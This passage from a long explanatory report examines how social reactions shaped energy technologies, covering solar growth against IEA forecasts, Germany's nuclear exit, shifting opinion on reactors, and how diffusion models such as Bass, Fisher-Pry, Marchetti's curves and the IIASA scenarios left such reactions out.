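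In Germany, veterans of the site occupation at Wyhl helped to found the Öko-Institut in nearby Freiburg in 1977. In 1980 its researchers published *Energiewende* (energy transition), in which they argued that the country could prosper without oil or uranium. These ideas won wider support after Chernobyl.

A German law that took effect in 1991 required utilities to buy wind and solar power at 90% of the average retail price. A Green member of parliament had drafted it with a Bavarian conservative, who wanted a fair price for the owners of small hydroelectric plants. The price was high enough to cover the cost of wind power but far too low for solar. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens guaranteed solar owners about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. The guaranteed price for new installations fell each year, so manufacturers had to keep cutting their costs. The same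 government negotiated Germany's exit from nuclear power.

German electricity customers subsidized solar power through a surcharge that peaked at nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. In 2009 the country installed about half of the world's new solar capacity. This demand gave manufacturers, increasingly in China, a reason to build larger factories.

Larger production then made panels cheaper. At a learning rate of 20%, a typical estimate for solar panels, ten doublings of total production cut the price by 89%. Prices actually fell further, from about five dollars per watt in 2000 to less than 20 cents by 2024. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, contrasts this with reactors, arguing that public opposition and regulation slowed construction, so the industry got less of the practice that might have made plants cheaper. The argument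 about reactors is uncertain because the history of their costs is disputed, but the link between growth and lower prices is well established for solar panels.

Official forecasters underestimated this growth for years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises industrial countries and is separate from the atomic agency in Vienna. The main scenario of its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected about 180 GW of solar panels worldwide in 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015 and had about 1,900 GW by the end of 2024, more than ten times the projection. Over 14 years, capacity outgrew the projection by about 18% a year. The AEC's worst long-range forecasts of nuclear capacity had been too high by 8 or 9% a year.

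The IEA replied to its critics that its scenarios were not forecasts. The main scenario projected the effects of policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so it left out any further support for renewables that voters might demand later. It also underestimated how fast the price of solar panels would fall.

Opponents of nuclear power predicted that renewables would grow, but misjudged how fast. In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Amory Lovins of Friends of the Earth described a "soft path" on which renewable sources would supply most American energy by 2025. They supplied about a tenth. Greenpeace's scenarios from around 2010 underestimated the growth of solar power, but by less than the International Energy Agency's did.

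Anti-nuclear campaigns were only one cause of the boom. Denmark had depended on imported oil for about 90% of its energy before the 1973 embargo, so it had a strong reason to seek alternatives whatever people thought of reactors. American laboratories invented the modern solar cell, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels before Germany did so on a large scale. By 2000 concern about climate change was also driving policy. Gregory Nemet, in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), credits several countries, none of which could have made solar power cheap alone. Cheap solar power would probably have come without the anti-nuclear movement, but some years later.

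In the first half of 2025, renewable sources, including hydroelectric dams, generated more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time, according to the research group Ember. Wind farms and large solar plants now also face opposition from residents in many countries. In 2025 the Trump administration halted new leases for offshore wind, and Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar power.

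### Comparing the cases

| | Supersonic airliners | GM crops in Europe | Irradiated food | Wind and solar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 500 to 805 American SSTs by 1990 | World sales of at least $20 billion in 2010 | Widespread use, with few figures | About 180 GW of solar in 2024 |
| **Outcome** | No American SSTs; 14 Concordes in service | World sales of about $11 billion; 112,000 hectares in the EU in 2019 | About 405,000 tonnes worldwide in 2005 | About 1,900 GW |
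| **How the reaction worked** | Votes in Congress, then a flight ban | Supermarkets and national governments | Labels and cautious food companies | Guaranteed prices for renewable power |
| **Main rival explanation** | Fuel and other operating costs | Crops less suited to Europe | Refrigeration, fumigants and poor taste | Oil shocks, climate policy and Asian manufacturing |
| **Did forecasters mention the reaction?** | Yes, from 1963 | Some officials and scholars did | They tested taste, not fear | The IEA counted existing policies but not future ones |
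| **Was the reaction binding?** | Yes, but costs would have kept sales low | Yes, for cultivation but not for animal feed | Probably, from the 1980s on | Yes, by speeding up growth |

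## How often do such reactions fail or reverse?

To estimate how often social reactions restrict a technology, a forecaster needs a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases that includes forgotten ones, not just famous ones such as supersonic airliners and genetically modified crops.

Suppose reactions bind for a fraction b of contested technologies, and that writers remember a fraction m of the binding cases and n of the others. The share of binding cases among the ones they remember is then:

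share = (b × m) / (b × m + (1 − b) × n)

With invented values of 10% for b, 80% for m and 5% for n, binding cases make up 64% of the remembered ones. An outcome that occurs in one case in ten could therefore easily look like the usual one.

### Contested technologies that spread anyway

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, had powerful opponents before it worked. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the IVF pioneers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe. In 1974 James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, told a congressional committee that "all hell will break loose" politically and morally after a successful embryo transfer. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks a Gallup poll found that 60% of Americans approved of IVF and 28% opposed it.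 More than ten million IVF children have been born since.

Opponents of IVF won some restrictions. Italy banned donated eggs and sperm in 2004, but its constitutional court overturned the ban ten years later. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children, and several clinics stopped treatment. The state's conservative legislature gave the clinics legal protection within three weeks, because so many voters wanted IVF or knew someone who had used it.

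Recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, first alarmed the scientists doing it. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Federal guidelines followed in 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered Harvard's plan for a new laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that the scientists might create an incurable disease or "even a monster". The council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field.

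The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal ones, and the council wrote the stricter safeguards into law. Congress considered several bills to regulate the field but passed none, and the federal government relaxed its guidelines as experiments went on without harm. The dispute delayed some experiments in Cambridge by about seven months, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

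Mobile phone masts provoked local campaigns across Britain from the late 1990s. An official inquiry led by the biologist William Stewart reported in 2000 that the evidence did not suggest a general health risk to people living near masts, though it advised caution. Campaigners stopped many masts, but the number in Britain still grew from about 20,000 in 2000 to about 50,000 ten years later. In the United States, a 1996 law barred local governments from refusing a mast because of its radio waves if those waves met federal limits. Arsonists attacked dozens of British masts in 2020 after rumours that 5G spread covid, and the operators repaired them.

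Most people who objected to a mobile phone mast owned a mobile phone. They wanted the network but disliked having a mast nearby, so an operator could usually satisfy them by moving it a few streets away. A utility that lost a reactor site had no similarly inexpensive solution.

### When does resistance bind?

Bauer's 1995 book compares nuclear power, computing and biotechnology, and likens resistance to pain in the body. Pain draws attention to a problem and forces a change of behaviour, but rarely stops the person altogether. By this reasoning, resistance will change a technology's design, timing or location more often than it will end the technology. The Cambridge review board fits this description well.

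Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation, covered nine disputes in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), from coffee to genetically modified salmon. He argued that people resist a technology more because of the losses they expect from it than because it is new. Resistance is strongest when the benefits seem likely to go to a few people and the risks to everyone, or when the risks seem near and the benefits distant. IVF and mobile phones had millions of obvious beneficiaries, whereas a reactor's customers could not tell its electricity from any other.

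Seven of Juma's nine technologies eventually spread almost everywhere: coffee, printing, margarine, tractors, alternating current, refrigeration and recorded music. But opposition restricted some of them for several generations before it failed. Ottoman Muslims did not begin printing books in Arabic script until almost three centuries after Gutenberg, and the American dairy industry secured a federal tax on margarine that lasted from 1886 to 1950. Juma chose cases with famous opposition, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how often opposition fails.

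The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that people held back despite a strong incentive to use them. Its essay *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, in which Korzekwa compared reactors with solar panels, draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. The first covers nuclear power. The second covers geoengineering, which might limit global warming by reflecting sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but activists and climate scientists have prevented even small experiments. The third covers human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

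Korzekwa draws several lessons about when restraint holds:

- Social norms are strongest when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would lose its standing among doctors as well as pay a fine.
- Regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they lean towards refusal.
- Scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than 20-fold in two years.
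- Norms are mostly local, which is why France built reactors and Italy banned them.

The main doubt raised in the essay itself is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. The essay also oversimplifies the history of reactors by attributing a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. The cost studies found that poor management and unfinished designs also added substantially to costs. Heninger, like Juma, chose cases because of the resistance to them.

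No systematic count of contested technologies seems to exist. It would require a list of technologies chosen regardless of whether anyone had objected to them, and an agreed test of what counts as a binding reaction. Researchers have come closer by studying individual projects. Leah Temper and colleagues (2020) mapped 649 cases of resistance to energy projects and found that more than a quarter of the projects had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. In *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012), the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed risky energy projects, selected whether or not anyone had protested. They found much less protest than earlier research on movements had led them to expect.

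Both results suggest that most projects do not face a binding reaction. They cannot be applied directly to whole technologies, because a national law can stop every reactor at once, while a company that loses one pipeline can still build another.

### Germany's exit

Germany twice passed a law to phase out nuclear power. In 2000 the government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities on limits that would have closed the last reactor in about 2022. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted.

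Within days Merkel ordered the oldest German reactors to shut down. Later that month the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, where wine growers had occupied the site at Wyhl. In June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The government extended that deadline by a few months after Russia cut gas supplies. The last three plants were producing about 5% of the country's electricity when they closed in April 2023, according to *German chancellor* (Zimová, 2026).

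This is stronger evidence of a binding reaction than any reactor that American utilities never ordered, because the owners had already paid for the plants, as at Zwentendorf in Austria. But the accident mostly restored the timetable set in 2000, by cancelling the extension that Merkel had granted six months before.

By the time the exit was complete, the public had turned against it. In April 2023 a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought it was wrong and 34% right. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, from Merkel's party, called the exit "a serious strategic mistake" and complained of too little generating capacity, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*. Two months later he said the decision was nevertheless irreversible: "I regret that, but it is like that." Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout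 'irreversible' but experts disagree* (2026) notes that some members of his party also disagreed.

In the doctoral dissertation *Risk to Reward*, Ainsworth (2026) attributes such reversals partly to ways of talking about nuclear power, as both a danger and a promise, that date back to the discovery of radioactivity. This may explain why arguments for reactors were already available, but the timing in Germany suggests that the 2022 energy crisis prompted the reversal there.

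Other governments have started to undo their bans. Couture and van de Wiel (2026) report in *The Nuclear Renaissance*, a sceptical review from the consultancy E3 Analytics, that Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. In June 2026, the lower house of Italy's parliament voted for a law to permit reactors. An earlier Italian attempt failed when 94% of voters rejected it in a referendum three months after Fukushima. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025 and has already taken steps towards a possible return to nuclear power, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

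The reversals came slowly. Belgium's law lasted 22 years, and the American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than 50. Someone who predicted, when either was enacted, that it would still be in force 20 years later would have been right.

### Opinion has changed more than construction

American opinion has also moved towards nuclear power, though not steadily. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports support of 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010 and 61% in 2025, with a majority opposed only in 2016, so the recent rise is mostly a recovery. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports a larger change on a more demanding question, whether the country should have more nuclear plants.

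People are less keen on a nuclear plant near home. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 53% would oppose one in their area and 45% would favour it. That is still a marked change from 2001, when 63% were against and 34% in favour (Gallup, 2026).

Much of the support is also weakly held. In the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, Bisconti (2026), who advises on how to strengthen this support, found 77% in favour, but most people held their view only "somewhat". In the previous year's survey, seeing a single graph of how reliably reactors run raised strong support from 29% to 44%. Support that changes this easily could presumably fall again after one accident.

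The number of reactors has not followed the polls. The world figures below are from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, as summarised in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who favour more nuclear plants | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Americans who favour a plant in their area | 34% (2001) | 45% (2026) |
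| Reactors in the United States | 111 (1990) | 94 (2025) |
| Reactors operating worldwide | 438 (2002) | 411 (mid-2026) |
| Nuclear share of world electricity | 17.5% (1996) | 8.8% (2025) |

Jim Green is an anti-nuclear campaigner, but the World Nuclear Association (2026), an industry group, gives nearly the same figure for nuclear power's share of electricity, about 9%. The association puts more emphasis on the record amount of electricity that reactors produced in 2025. Both descriptions are accurate, because total electricity use has grown much faster than nuclear output.

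Over two decades, 104 reactors started up and 101 closed worldwide, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). China accounted for 51 of the start-ups and none of the closures, so the rest of the world opened 53 reactors and closed 101.

In 2023 more than 20 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and 38 have now joined. Quiggin (2026), in *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, calculates that the United States, Britain and France would have to add 330 GW between them to meet the pledge. By June 2026 the three countries had made one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell in England.

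### Restarts, data centres and their critics

The quickest way to add nuclear power is to reopen a closed plant. American companies are trying to revive three, with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW and up to $4.4 billion in federal loans: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called Crane. McDermott (2026), in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, reports that all three closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, so reopening them reverses a commercial decision more than a social one. The economics changed because Google and Microsoft, which need steady low-carbon power for data centres, will pay a premium for the output of Duane Arnold and Crane.

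Palisades is the most advanced. In late October the energy secretary said it might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*). On 30 November it had all its fuel but was still shut down for tests (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). A fuel assembly that tilted during loading, not opponents, caused the latest delay, because engineers had to build a machine to retrieve it.

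Technology companies have also signed contracts for new reactors. The agreements and targets that Couture and van de Wiel list for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft add up to about 15 GW, roughly a sixth of American nuclear capacity. Part of that comes from existing plants. Most of the rest depends on small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in factories. The technology companies do not expect these reactors before the 2030s.

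Critics object to different parts of the revival. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that challenged the AEC over core cooling, told McDermott that the old plants were designed for the natural disasters of their time, and that their owners are not spending enough to make them safe in a harsher climate. A storm damaged the Duane Arnold plant just before it was due to close. Jack Spencer of the conservative Heritage Foundation supports the restarts but not the loans, because he thinks companies with such eager customers should not need public money.

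Couture and van de Wiel argue mainly from cost and construction time. Five Western projects that began after 2000 exceeded their first estimates by about 180% on average, and the reactors at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France took 18 and 17 years to build. Ten billion dollars would buy less than one such reactor, while the same money could have solar panels running within a year. This comparison overstates solar power's advantage, because a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors and none at night. But the construction record is a serious problem for the nuclear revival, and these reactors ran late even in countries whose governments wanted them.

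### Stewart Brand's forecast

Stewart Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas popular with the counterculture. In *Environmental Heresies* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), he predicted that within ten years "the mainstream of the environmental movement will reverse its opinion and activism" on nuclear power. Forecasts of social responses rarely include a group, a direction and a deadline, as this one does. Brand expected climate change to be the reason, with the movement's scientists gradually persuading its romantics.

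The forecast had not come true by its deadline. Just after it passed, in June 2016, Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council, two large American environmental groups, joined PG&E in a plan to close Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant. Gallup also found that year that a majority of Americans opposed nuclear power.

Brand was partly right about the direction. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists supported aid for existing reactors that met safety standards, and in 2022 Finland's Green party endorsed nuclear power. California's legislature voted the same year to keep Diablo Canyon open until 2030. ecoAmerica, which campaigns on climate change, welcomed growing support for reactors in its *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025). But Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth still oppose them. Jim Green, who runs the nuclear campaign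 of Friends of the Earth Australia, published *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge* (2026) at the start of the year.

Brand was more accurate about why people would support nuclear power than about which group would. Among Americans who want more nuclear plants, 40% told Pew that their main reason was clean or low-carbon energy. Yet 69% of Republicans wanted more plants, compared with 52% of Democrats.

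Brand had also warned that one more accident like Chernobyl, probably in an old Russian reactor, would make the taboo on nuclear power permanent. Fukushima came before the deadline, which partly excuses the missed date, but the taboo has since weakened. Brand's larger mistake was to think that wind, solar power and energy savings together would supply only "a fraction of enough", so that environmentalists who took climate change seriously would have to accept reactors. But solar panels and wind turbines became cheap, and most environmental groups were able to campaign against both coal and nuclear power.

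## Why do models of how technologies spread leave such reactions out?

The best-known diffusion models describe buyers. In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published one for household goods such as refrigerators and televisions. People in the Bass model buy either because an outside influence such as advertising persuades them or because they copy people who have already bought.

dN/dt = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

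N is the number of people who have bought so far, and dN/dt is the number of new buyers per year. The ceiling m is the number who will ever buy, so m − N people have yet to buy. The strength of outside influence, p, is typically about 0.03 for consumer goods, and the strength of imitation, q, is about 0.38. With these values, people at first buy at a rate of 3% of the potential market a year. Once half the market has bought, the remaining people buy at a rate of 22% of their number a year.

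People who have not bought can do only one thing in this model, which is to buy later. That is reasonable for refrigerators, because a household needs nobody's permission to own one. But the wine growers who occupied the site at Wyhl were never going to buy a reactor, so the formula has no place for them. A forecaster who wants to include them has to add a term. Suppose that each reactor creates opponents as well as imitators, and that w is the strength of the opposition:

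dN/dt = (p + (q − w) × N/m) × (m − N)

If w is larger than q, growth stops when N/m reaches p/(w − q). If p is 0.03 and w exceeds q by 0.10, building stops at 30% of the market, even though buyers wanted the rest too. Marketing researchers have used similar terms to model products that disappoint customers. In 1984 Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Roger Kerin published a model that included negative word of mouth. The mathematics is easy, but a forecaster has little basis for choosing w before anyone has protested.

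### What two early figures can show

Around 1970 John Fisher and Robert Pry, of the reactor manufacturer General Electric, proposed a simpler model, in which a new technology replaces an old one:

f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

Here f is the new technology's market share, 1 − f is the old one's, t is the year, t₀ is the year in which the two shares are equal, k is the pace of replacement, and exp means the number e raised to the power in brackets. The ratio of new to old therefore grows by the same percentage every year. Its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line, which can be drawn from two observations.

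According to *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979), Fisher and Pry assumed that once a technology has taken a few percent of its market, it will go on to take all of it. Their examples included steel furnaces and paints, where few people outside the industry cared which product won.

American nuclear power had passed a few percent by the mid-1970s. Figures from the Energy Information Administration put its share of electricity at 1.4% in 1970 and 9.0% in 1975. The ratio f/(1 − f) therefore rose from 0.0142 to 0.0989, and k is the logarithm of the second divided by the first, over five years:

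k = ln(0.0989 / 0.0142) / 5 = 0.39 per year

On this line, reactors supply half of the country's electricity by about 1981 and 90% by about 1987. The actual share was 11% in 1980 and later levelled off near 20%.

Much of this error comes from assuming that reactors could take the whole market. The ordinary logistic curve allows for a lower ceiling, K:

f/(K − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the year the share reaches half of K. The table gives three curves that pass exactly through the 1970 and 1975 figures. The 60% ceiling is the share of capacity that Goodman and Krymm thought reactors could economically reach.

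| Ceiling K | Pace k | 1973 | 1980 | 1985 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 | 4.4% | 41% | 83% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 4.4% | 34% | 54% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.48 | 4.8% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Actual share | – | 4.5% | 11% | 16% | 20% |

In 1973 the three curves differ by less than half a percentage point, so a forecaster could not have used that year's figure to choose between them. While f is small, K − f is almost equal to K, and growth looks exponential whatever the ceiling is. The ceiling can be estimated only when growth slows, about halfway up the curve, and even then only roughly. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, the physicist Theodore Modis fits a logistic curve to the world's total energy use. The data cover 62% of the curve, but the ceiling is still uncertain by 14% in either direction.

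A social response could change any part of this formula. A moratorium on new plants lowers the ceiling, and slower licensing slows the pace. A sudden event can also change growth so abruptly that no single pair of values for K and k fits the years both before and after it, as happened with the Austrian referendum.

A lower k only delays a technology's success, whereas a lower ceiling prevents it. If k had halved after 1975 and the ceiling had stayed at 100%, reactors would still have supplied 93% of American electricity in 2000. For their share to be only 20%, k would have had to fall by about 90%. Reactors supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity, so the American ceiling of 20% was not a technical limit. It depended on American costs, demand and politics, which could not be inferred from two early market shares.

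### Marchetti's clock

The boldest use of the logistic model came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, which had taken part in the project behind Nowotny's study of the nuclear controversy. In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist there, began to treat wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for a single market.

With more than two competitors, a source can't simply rise until it owns the market. In the version by Marchetti and his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic, each source rises along one logistic curve, passes through a peak and declines along another. Only one source is near its peak at any time, and its share is whatever the others leave:

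share of the peaking source = 1 − (sum of all the other shares)

Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried the model on about 300 data sets and found that it fit all of them well. In their strongest test, they fitted the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and compared them with the next half century. The largest error, for natural gas, was about 7 percentage points, despite a depression and a world war. They wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". A new energy source took about 100 years to grow from 1% of the world market to 50%.

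On this view, a social response is a disturbance that the system will absorb, and sometimes that is true. For example, after strict safety rules cut the output of American underground coal mines, extrapolating the latest figures suggested that underground mining would disappear by 1980. Marchetti and Nakicenovic called that very unlikely and expected the old trend to return within a few years. Underground mines still produced about a third of American coal in 2000.

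Marchetti and Nakicenovic were also too careful to forecast nuclear power by drawing a line through two points. They noted that a new source of energy usually grows fast at first, helped by funding and confidence from outside the market, and slows once it has 2 or 3% of the market. Nuclear power had only just reached that stage, so they thought the data could not yet show its long-run pace. They chose a deliberately low pace themselves, based partly on official construction plans. Their main curve gave nuclear power 6% of the world's primary energy (energy before conversion into electricity or fuel) in 2000. The actual share was between 6 and 7%, so they did far better than the IAEA's forecasters. But their accuracy owed little to the logistic model, because they had put the 6% into it themselves.

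For American electricity, one curve continued the early growth, and a slower one was based on the plants under construction or planned. The slower curve reached about 30% in 2000, less than half the level of the other. Allowing for a slowdown after the early boost therefore removed most of the error without any theory of how the public would behave.

The modelers had no good way to account for a society refusing a technology outright. They called the outlook for nuclear power in Austria "extremely confused" because the country's only plant stood idle after voters rejected it in a referendum. To show how nuclear power would affect the other fuels, they then drew a curve on which it reached 4% of Austrian energy by 2000, but no nuclear power plant ever opened in the country.

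The model did worse on older fuels, for which it had far more data. Marchetti and Nakicenovic predicted that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany's energy supply by 2000, but it was still Germany's largest source of energy that year. They also predicted a fairly rapid end to coal worldwide, which did not happen.

According to Modis, coal and gas began to deviate from Marchetti's lines in the mid-1960s, before he published them. Supporters of the model expected the deviations to disappear, and IIASA was still publishing the original picture in 2002. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti had been wrong to think nobody could influence the energy system, because many forces had reshaped it after 1973. Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff also find in *Technology substitution in the energy market* that national data have deviated further from the model in recent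 decades.

Fisher and Pry had warned that the model could fail because some parts of a market may be "locked", so that the new technology never takes them over. A country whose voters refuse reactors is locked in this sense, and so is a steelworks that needs coal, though for different reasons.

### Are the environmentalists already in the curve?

Modis accepts that Marchetti's original picture has failed but still defends the method, arguing that environmentalists' past actions "have all been folded in" to the fitted curve. His defence holds only if politicians keep responding to the public in proportion to how loudly it makes its demands, as they did during the period used to fit the curve.

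The argument is sound when the influence is steady. If protest has delayed one plant in ten throughout the past 30 years, growth over that period already reflects those delays, and subtracting them would count them twice.

A fitted curve does not reflect a reaction that begins or suddenly strengthens after the fitting period, and American nuclear power shows that the data may miss even a reaction within that period. The Calvert Cliffs ruling and the core cooling hearings both took place between 1970 and 1975, but nuclear power's share of electricity kept climbing because the reactors that opened in those years had been ordered in the 1960s. If the hearings persuaded a utility not to order a reactor in 1973, the loss would not appear in the electricity figures until the 1980s. A curve reflects a reaction only if the reaction began at least one construction period before the data end. Modis's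 defence is therefore stronger for products that firms can make in months than for power stations that take ten years to build. A forecaster who tracked orders instead of electricity would have noticed the change sooner.

Modis's own forecast for nuclear power has a similar problem. Nuclear power's share of world energy rose, peaked and fell, so no straight line fits the whole record. He uses only the years 2012 to 2020, when the share followed a steady trend. His curve includes the reaction to Fukushima only because it starts just after the accident, and a forecaster working in 2010 could not have chosen that starting point.

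He also had to regroup the fuels to get straight lines for the period since 1965, putting coal with oil because both pollute heavily. Tessaleno Devezas and colleagues had earlier put oil with gas, because companies extract and transport them in similar ways. With this much freedom to choose the groups and the starting date, a good fit to the past is weaker evidence about the future.

Modis forecasts that nuclear energy will grow by only about 15% between 2025 and 2050. If the countries that have pledged to triple nuclear capacity do so, his forecast will prove too low, and he will have missed a social response in favour of reactors.

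### The IIASA scenarios

IIASA's main energy study used a much larger model that did not depend on logistic curves. Wolf Häfele, a German physicist who had led West Germany's breeder reactor programme, directed more than 140 scientists over seven years. They published the results in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*. *A Global and Long-Range Picture of Energy Developments* (Häfele, 1980) summarises the two main scenarios for 2030. World energy use rises from 8.2 terawatts (thousands of gigawatts) to 22 in the low scenario, with 3,000 GW of nuclear capacity, and to about 36 in the high one, with 4,800 GW.

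The world now has less than 400 GW of nuclear capacity. Low demand explains little of the gap between that and the low scenario, because Modis expects world energy use in 2030 to be equivalent to about 21 terawatts. In the American forecasts, by contrast, demand accounted for most of the error.

The part of the model that chose between energy sources, called MESSAGE, looked for the cheapest way to meet demand. In simplified form:

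minimise the sum of c × x / (1 + r)^t over all sources and years

x is the energy from one source in year t, c is its cost per unit, and r is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. The solution must satisfy two conditions: the sources together have to meet demand every year, and no source can exceed its limit, u. The limits covered such things as how much coal a region could mine and how fast it could build new plants. Public opposition could have entered the model as a higher c or a lower u for reactors.

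Häfele's team decided to leave social reactions out. He writes that predictions 50 years ahead would need "political and societal considerations that we did not include". One reason was that IIASA had 17 member countries, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, and was meant to let scientists from both sides work together. Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, explain that such an institute deals with facts more than with "perceptions of a given society". The team did study a worldwide moratorium on nuclear power as an alternative scenario, but it worked out only the high and low scenarios in great detail, and publicised those.

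### Keepin and Wynne's critique

Bill Keepin, an American scientist, came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models and became their best-known critic. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) describes how he tried to reproduce the results with a hand calculator. For Western Europe, Japan and a few other countries, he used the cheapest category of oil first, at the highest rate the team's assumptions allowed, and moved to the next when it ran out. His results matched the computer's almost exactly, and the same method worked for coal and gas. He concluded that the analysts had in effect written the answers into the assumptions.

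He also found that small changes in the assumptions led to large changes in the results. Breeder reactors owed their large share to a 2% cost advantage that began 25 years in the future. When he raised nuclear costs by 16% and the limit on coal mining by what he called 7%, nuclear power disappeared from the projection for North America by 2030. Keepin and Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, brought the critique to a wide audience in *Nature* in 1984.

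Häfele and Rogner put the changes into the real model and got a different result from Keepin's. In the original low scenario, North American reactors delivered an average of 491 GW in 2030. With nuclear costs 16% higher and 7% more coal, they still delivered 160 GW. Keepin's result had no reactors only because his 7% was the extra coal over 50 years, and his coal limit for 2030 was almost 40% above the original. Even with that limit, the model still included 17 GW of nuclear power.

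Häfele and Rogner were right about the coal, but their own model run supports Keepin's broader point. In that run, a modest rise in costs and a little more coal removed two-thirds of the region's nuclear power. By then the cost of American reactors had already risen several times over. They acknowledge that models of this type "flip-flop", because the slightest cost advantage can switch the solution from one energy source to another.

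Because of this sensitivity, the model could have shown the effect of a protest movement. Suppose opponents keep a finished reactor idle for six years, and interest after inflation is 4%. The plant then costs 27% more by the time it opens. Construction accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so the electricity costs 16 to 19% more, an increase at least as large as the one Keepin tested. If such delays had been common, entering them as a cost would have removed much of the nuclear power from the North American scenario. The analysts could have tested this without a theory of protest, by assuming that reactors would open late.

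Häfele and Rogner's main defence is that they used the model to check whether several conceivable futures were consistent, not to make forecasts. For example, they checked that two regions were not both counted as importing the same barrel of oil. Many modellers would still agree with this defence, and *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) takes a similar position in its title. But *Energy in a Finite World* presented the high and low scenarios as "spanning the conceivable evolutions" of the world's energy systems. Their range for nuclear power, 3,000 to 4,800 GW, did not span the possibilities, since the actual figure is likely to be less than a seventh of the lower number. Häfele also drew what he called robust conclusions from the scenarios. By Keepin's calculation, one of them implied opening a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years.

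### The 2023 re-examination

*Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making* (Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues, 2023) returned to the IIASA scenarios as an example of how a model can make some policies look more certain than they are, and so close off alternatives. A longer early draft, *Unpacking uncertainty in the modelling process for energy policy making* (2021), notes that the European Commission used the scenarios in developing its energy policy. It also recounts a dispute with the ecologist C. S. Holling, whose concept of resilience Häfele had borrowed to support his plans. Holling dismissed the team's proposals for huge nuclear parks and energy islands as "bad science fiction".

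The draft adds little new evidence about the scenarios themselves. It repeats Keepin's figure of 7% for coal without Häfele and Rogner's correction. It also gives nuclear power's projected share in 2030 as 77% without specifying the total. That figure matches nuclear power's share of North American electricity in the low scenario, but its projected share of the world's primary energy was about 23%.

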